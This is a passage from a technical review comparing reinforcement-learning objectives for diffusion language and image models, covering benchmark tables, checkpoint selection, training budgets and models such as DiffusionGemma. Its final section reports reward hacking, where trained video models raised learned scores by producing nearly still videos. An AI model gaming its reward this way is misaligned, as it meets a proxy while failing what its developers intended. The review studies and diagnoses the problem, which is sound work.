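| Before training | 79.2 | 32.4 | 24.2 | 26.9 | 40.7 |
| d1 | 81.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 46.1 |
| SPG | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 | 72.7 |
| MAPG | 85.9 | 42.2 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 73.6 |
| RSPO | 82.6 | 42.1 | 78.8 | 92.1 | 73.9 |
| DTM | 81.6 | 36.0 | 81.3 | 99.2 | 74.5 |
| PACT | 89.1 | 44.4 | 79.9 | 99.5 | 78.2 |

Apart from PACT, the best methods in the two groups score almost the same, with 73.9% for RSPO, which is likelihood-based, and 74.5% for DTM, which is likelihood-free. The differences within each group are far larger. Likelihood-based methods range from 46.1% to 73.9%, and likelihood-free ones from 60.7% for DMPO to 78.2% for PACT. The grouping is also debatable, because MAPG counts as likelihood-based even though it scores the steps that the decoder took and never estimates the probability of a whole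 answer.

The planning tasks, Countdown and Sudoku, account for about 29 of the 32 points between d1 and PACT. The order is different on mathematics, where DTM averages 58.8% over GSM8K and MATH500, below every likelihood-based method in the table, including d1 at 59.9%. PACT's 3.7-point lead over DTM comes entirely from mathematics, since the two are nearly equal on the planning tasks.

PACT also outscores the likelihood-based methods in the table on mathematics, by 3.0 points on GSM8K and 2.2 on MATH500, though the MATH500 lead is only about one standard error. The table omits JustGRPO, which computes exact likelihoods from left to right and scored 89.1% on GSM8K and 45.1% on MATH500. JustGRPO trained all the model's weights and decoded one token per step, so its results are only loosely comparable with PACT's, but they show that a method that uses sequence likelihoods can reach the same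 level.

Methods that use exact probabilities don't always do better on mathematics than methods that use approximate bounds. PACT, JustGRPO and MAPG use probabilities that the denoiser gives exactly, which might explain why they do well on mathematics. But AGRPO also scores recorded steps, and it averages only 61.2% on the two mathematics sets, less than SPG and RSPO, which use approximate bounds.

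### How comparable the scores are

For the table, Singh and Belilovsky retrained AGRPO, wd1 and DMPO with the original code for 900 batches of 128 answers, and tested them in the same way as PACT. They copied the other scores from earlier papers. Retraining can change a score a great deal. DMPO's developers reported 63.8% on Sudoku, *GDSD* lists 24.6%, and the new run reached 42.4%.

Even the untrained model's score differs between papers. Singh and Belilovsky obtained 79.2% on GSM8K, while the table in *Discrete Tilt Matching* that lists SPG at 86.1% gives the untrained model 77.2%. PACT therefore gained 9.9 points over its starting score, and SPG gained 8.9 over the lower one. PACT's final score is 3.0 points higher than SPG's, but its gain is 1.0 point larger.

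For Sudoku, the prompts differ too. Most rows report results with three solved examples in the prompt, but RSPO and DAM used none. The examples alone raise the untrained model's score by about 20 points, from between 6 and 7% in other papers to 26.9%. RSPO's 92.1% is therefore a larger improvement than it looks next to SPG's 94.0%.

#### Picking the best checkpoint

Singh and Belilovsky tested each run every 25 batches and reported the best of its 36 test scores. If all 36 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best one would score about 2.1 standard errors above its true accuracy, or 4.7 points on MATH500. The real inflation must be smaller because the checkpoints are tested on the same 500 problems, so their errors are correlated. It could still be as large as many of the differences between methods.

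Other papers choose the checkpoint differently. The AGRPO paper, for example, uses the best one from the last 150 steps. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of problems would remove this bias but require some extra evaluation.

#### AGRPO on Countdown

Scores for the same method can vary widely, as AGRPO's do on Countdown. An early version of the AGRPO paper reported 40.0% with 256 positions, and the current version reports 79.7%. Singh and Belilovsky ran the version of the released code that matches the current paper, with its refinements for sampling steps turned on, and got 42.2%. They have not found the cause of the gap, but too little training is an unlikely explanation because their 900 batches were at the upper end of what the paper uses.

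Their table uses the 42.2% figure, which gives AGRPO a four-task average of 61.9%. With 79.7%, the average would be 71.3%, close to SPG's. This one disputed result changes the average by 9.4 points, more than twice PACT's lead over the next best method.

#### SPG on Countdown

With 256 positions, SPG scores 70.7% on Countdown in Singh and Belilovsky's table but 51.95% in the DiPOD paper by Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues used SPG's own random seeds, but runs with the same seed can still differ because small differences in hardware or software can grow during training. With 512 positions, both papers report 70.3% for SPG, so either the two runs agreed unusually well or Jiang and colleagues copied that figure.

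DiPOD's apparent improvement over SPG depends on which SPG score is used as the baseline. DiPOD scores 80.08%, which is 28 points above the lower SPG score and 9 points above the higher one. Several runs of each method would show which gap is more accurate.

#### Unequal training

Training budgets differ between papers, and comparisons can mislead even when budgets are equal. On Sudoku, wd1 reached 32.1% in the new run, compared with 76.4% after 12,500 steps in the original work. The prompts were different, but a short run also puts slower-learning methods at a disadvantage.

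The comparison between PACT and AGRPO is the most careful one, because both methods used the same number of rollouts, and Singh and Belilovsky measured the computing time. PACT's 900 batches took 165 GPU-hours and AGRPO's took 150. On GSM8K, PACT reached AGRPO's best accuracy after 28.6 GPU-hours, while AGRPO needed 53.4. PACT led by 2.6 points when each method had used 50 GPU-hours, and by 5.1 points when each had used 150.

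PACT and AGRPO differed in their training settings as well as their objectives. Singh and Belilovsky trained PACT with the same answer length and block size as the test, 256 positions in blocks of 32. AGRPO ran with its released settings of 384 positions, blocks of 12 and a random unmasking order. It also trained fewer added weights and, on GSM8K, used a quarter of PACT's learning rate. Some of PACT's advantage could come from these settings, and running AGRPO with PACT's settings would show how much.

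### Whether the estimator matters more than the loss

Even comparable scores would not show how much the likelihood estimate matters, because the methods differ in several other ways. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, varied the parts separately for image generation. They conclude that how the likelihood is estimated matters much more than the loss. This seems to support the view that likelihood is the bottleneck, but their solution is the ELBO, the same kind of bound that many text researchers blame for the problem.

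They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps. The reward was GenEval, a test of whether the picture contains the right objects, in the colours and numbers the prompt asks for. They estimated likelihoods either by adding up the log-probabilities of the recorded steps or by computing an ELBO from the finished picture with new noise. They also compared a random sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, with a deterministic one. The table gives the final GenEval scores, where 1 is perfect.

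| Loss | Recorded steps, random sampler | ELBO, random sampler | ELBO, deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Policy gradient with a penalty for leaving the previous model | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Squared difference between log-ratio and advantage | – | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GRPO | – | – | 0.94 |

These scores don't clearly support the conclusion. Only the first row compares both estimators with the same loss and sampler, and there the recorded steps score slightly higher. Classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt but doubles the sampling work, raised the score for recorded steps to 0.95. With the ELBO and the random sampler, changing the loss raised the score from 0.90 to 0.96, a bigger effect than changing the estimator had.

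The main argument for the ELBO is speed. Choi and colleagues compared the time it took to reach a score of 0.95 with that of FlowGRPO, an earlier method that applies GRPO to recorded steps. The ELBO was 1.24 times as fast with the random sampler and 4.68 times as fast with the deterministic one. Most of the speedup therefore comes from the deterministic sampler, which needs about 10 steps per picture instead of 40. The ELBO can use this sampler because it needs only the finished picture, whereas FlowGRPO needs a probability for each step, and deterministic steps have no usable probability.

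Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether accurate likelihoods are what helps. The ELBO averages prediction errors over noise levels, and they tried three ways of weighting those levels. One weighting follows from the KL divergence between whole denoising paths, so it is the closest of the three to a true likelihood bound, but it was the only one that failed to give stable training and strong results. The simpler weightings worked well, even with a single noise level per image.

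#### Carrying the result over to text

Choi and colleagues leave diffusion language models to future work, and there are reasons to expect different results. A masked diffusion model gives an exact probability for every token it generates, so recording the steps doesn't require a slower sampler. This removes the main source of the speed-up for images. The ELBO may also work less well for text, because one wrong digit can ruin an answer, while a picture can tolerate many small errors.

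The results on clipping also differ between images and text. For images, removing clipping did no harm, and the three losses without it did slightly better than GRPO with the deterministic sampler. For text, GRPO training collapsed until StableDRL clipped the ratios more strictly.

The controlled experiments on text suggest that both the estimator and the loss matter. Drawing every block exactly once improved results without a change to the loss, and adding negative weights improved wd1 without a change to the estimator.

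ESPO's Sudoku experiment comes closest to the design that Choi and colleagues used, and it shows that the choice of estimator and the choice of ratio interact. The better estimator, the ELBO, gave lasting gains only when the researchers also used a single ratio for the whole answer. For text, there may be no general answer to which of the two choices matters more.

#### Dropping the likelihood from image training

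*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors, does not use likelihoods. Its method, RVM, multiplies an image model's ordinary training loss by the reward. This loss measures how well the model predicts the direction from noise to picture. RVM can also add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. On a task that rewards legible text in pictures, RVM reached an accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.94 for the best ELBO method from the earlier study.

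The follow-up proves that an ELBO policy gradient gives the same update as a reward-weighted training loss when the samples come from the current policy. The importance ratio is then 1, and the likelihood enters the update only through the prediction error. The same holds for text, where FPO closely matches the first update of GDSD, although only GDSD is classed as likelihood-free.

### Reward training in larger models

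Developers of models larger than LLaDA-8B-Instruct have made different choices. Bie and colleagues trained LLaDA2.0, which has up to 100 billion parameters, on human preferences with DPO. They replaced each log-likelihood with an ELBO computed block by block, and set DPO's β, which controls how closely the model stays to the reference model, to 0.1. LLaDA2.1, the successor to LLaDA2.0, uses a policy gradient method called ELBO-based block-level policy optimisation. Its objective multiplies the advantage by a clipped probability ratio, again using the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood.

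The largest open models in this family therefore use the kind of objective that much of the research on small models criticises. This shows that bounds and clipped ratios are practical at that scale. Testing whether they are the best choice would require training the same model with a rival objective.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that a Google DeepMind team built from Gemma 4, an autoregressive model. It has 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of them active for each token. DiffusionGemma starts each block of 256 positions with random tokens instead of masks, and it can revise any token until the block is finished. An answer can therefore be reached by even more paths than in a masked model, and the formulas for masked text don't apply directly.

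After supervised fine-tuning, the team combined reward training with sampler distillation, which teaches a model to produce answers of the same quality in fewer steps. The model acts as its own teacher by generating answers with a high limit on the number of steps. A joint objective then uses these answers to raise the reward and shorten generation. The report gives no formula for this objective, so readers can't tell whether the objective estimates a likelihood.

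The average score on LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 10 points. The number of tokens per forward pass rose from 5 to nearly 20, and answers shortened by almost half. But the team trained both parts together, so the results don't show how much the reward contributed.

The training also made the model's predictions more certain. Its decoder stops when the predictions are confident and stable, so greater certainty means fewer steps. Longer training kept increasing the speed even after the reward had levelled off. In the work on TraFL and RLDF, by contrast, loss of variety is a danger. Whether greater certainty is good or bad depends partly on whether users want one fast answer or several different attempts.

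DiffusionGemma still scores below the model it came from, with 73.2% against 82.3% on GPQA-Diamond and 69.1% against 77.1% on LiveCodeBench. The team attributes the gap partly to the short fine-tuning stage and the emphasis on speed during reward training.

One of its side experiments tested DiffusionGemma on 9×9 Sudoku. The model at first solved no puzzles, and in the example that the team prints, it never gives a final grid. Supervised fine-tuning of a small set of added weights, without any reward, raised its accuracy to 84.4%. A large jump on Sudoku can therefore come from learning the format and the procedure, so it is weak evidence for a particular reward objective.

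### Preferences, safety and reward hacking

Comparisons between objectives rely mostly on answers that a program can check, and there is much less evidence about human preferences. When Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5 on preference pairs, the noisiest likelihood estimate gave the best score on Arena-Hard's chat prompts, so a less noisy estimate did not reliably produce answers the judge preferred.

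DiffusionGemma's reward training targeted helpfulness, among other qualities, but the benchmarks in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cover mathematics, code, knowledge, images, instruction following and tool use. Neither these benchmarks nor Singh and Belilovsky's four tasks test how a model responds to harmful requests, so they don't show whether reward training strengthens or weakens its refusals.

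Reward hacking means that a model raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. Ma and colleagues name fragile reward design as one of three main obstacles to using reward-trained diffusion models in practice. In the earlier text example, rewards from the separate grader rose while task performance stayed the same.

The clearest measurements come from video. When Choi and colleagues, who developed RVM, trained a video model with learned scores for text alignment, motion quality and visual quality, the videos became almost still, and a measure of movement fell from 54.17 to 2.78. Replacing the visual-quality score with a model of human preferences raised the overall benchmark score from 71.04 to 80.39, but the movement measure reached only 5.56. A reward that explicitly tracks motion raised the movement measure to 75.00 and the overall score to 84.13. This fixed the problem without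 changing the objective, so the fault lay in the rewards.

Likelihood estimates could matter more with learned rewards than with checkable answers. A checker can still verify an answer after the model has moved far from the reference model, and AGRPO and wd1 improved without any penalty for moving away from it. A learned reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so the penalty becomes an important protection against reward hacking. In many diffusion methods, that penalty is computed from the same ELBO or one-pass estimate as the rest of the objective, so it will miss any real change in the answers that the estimate misses.
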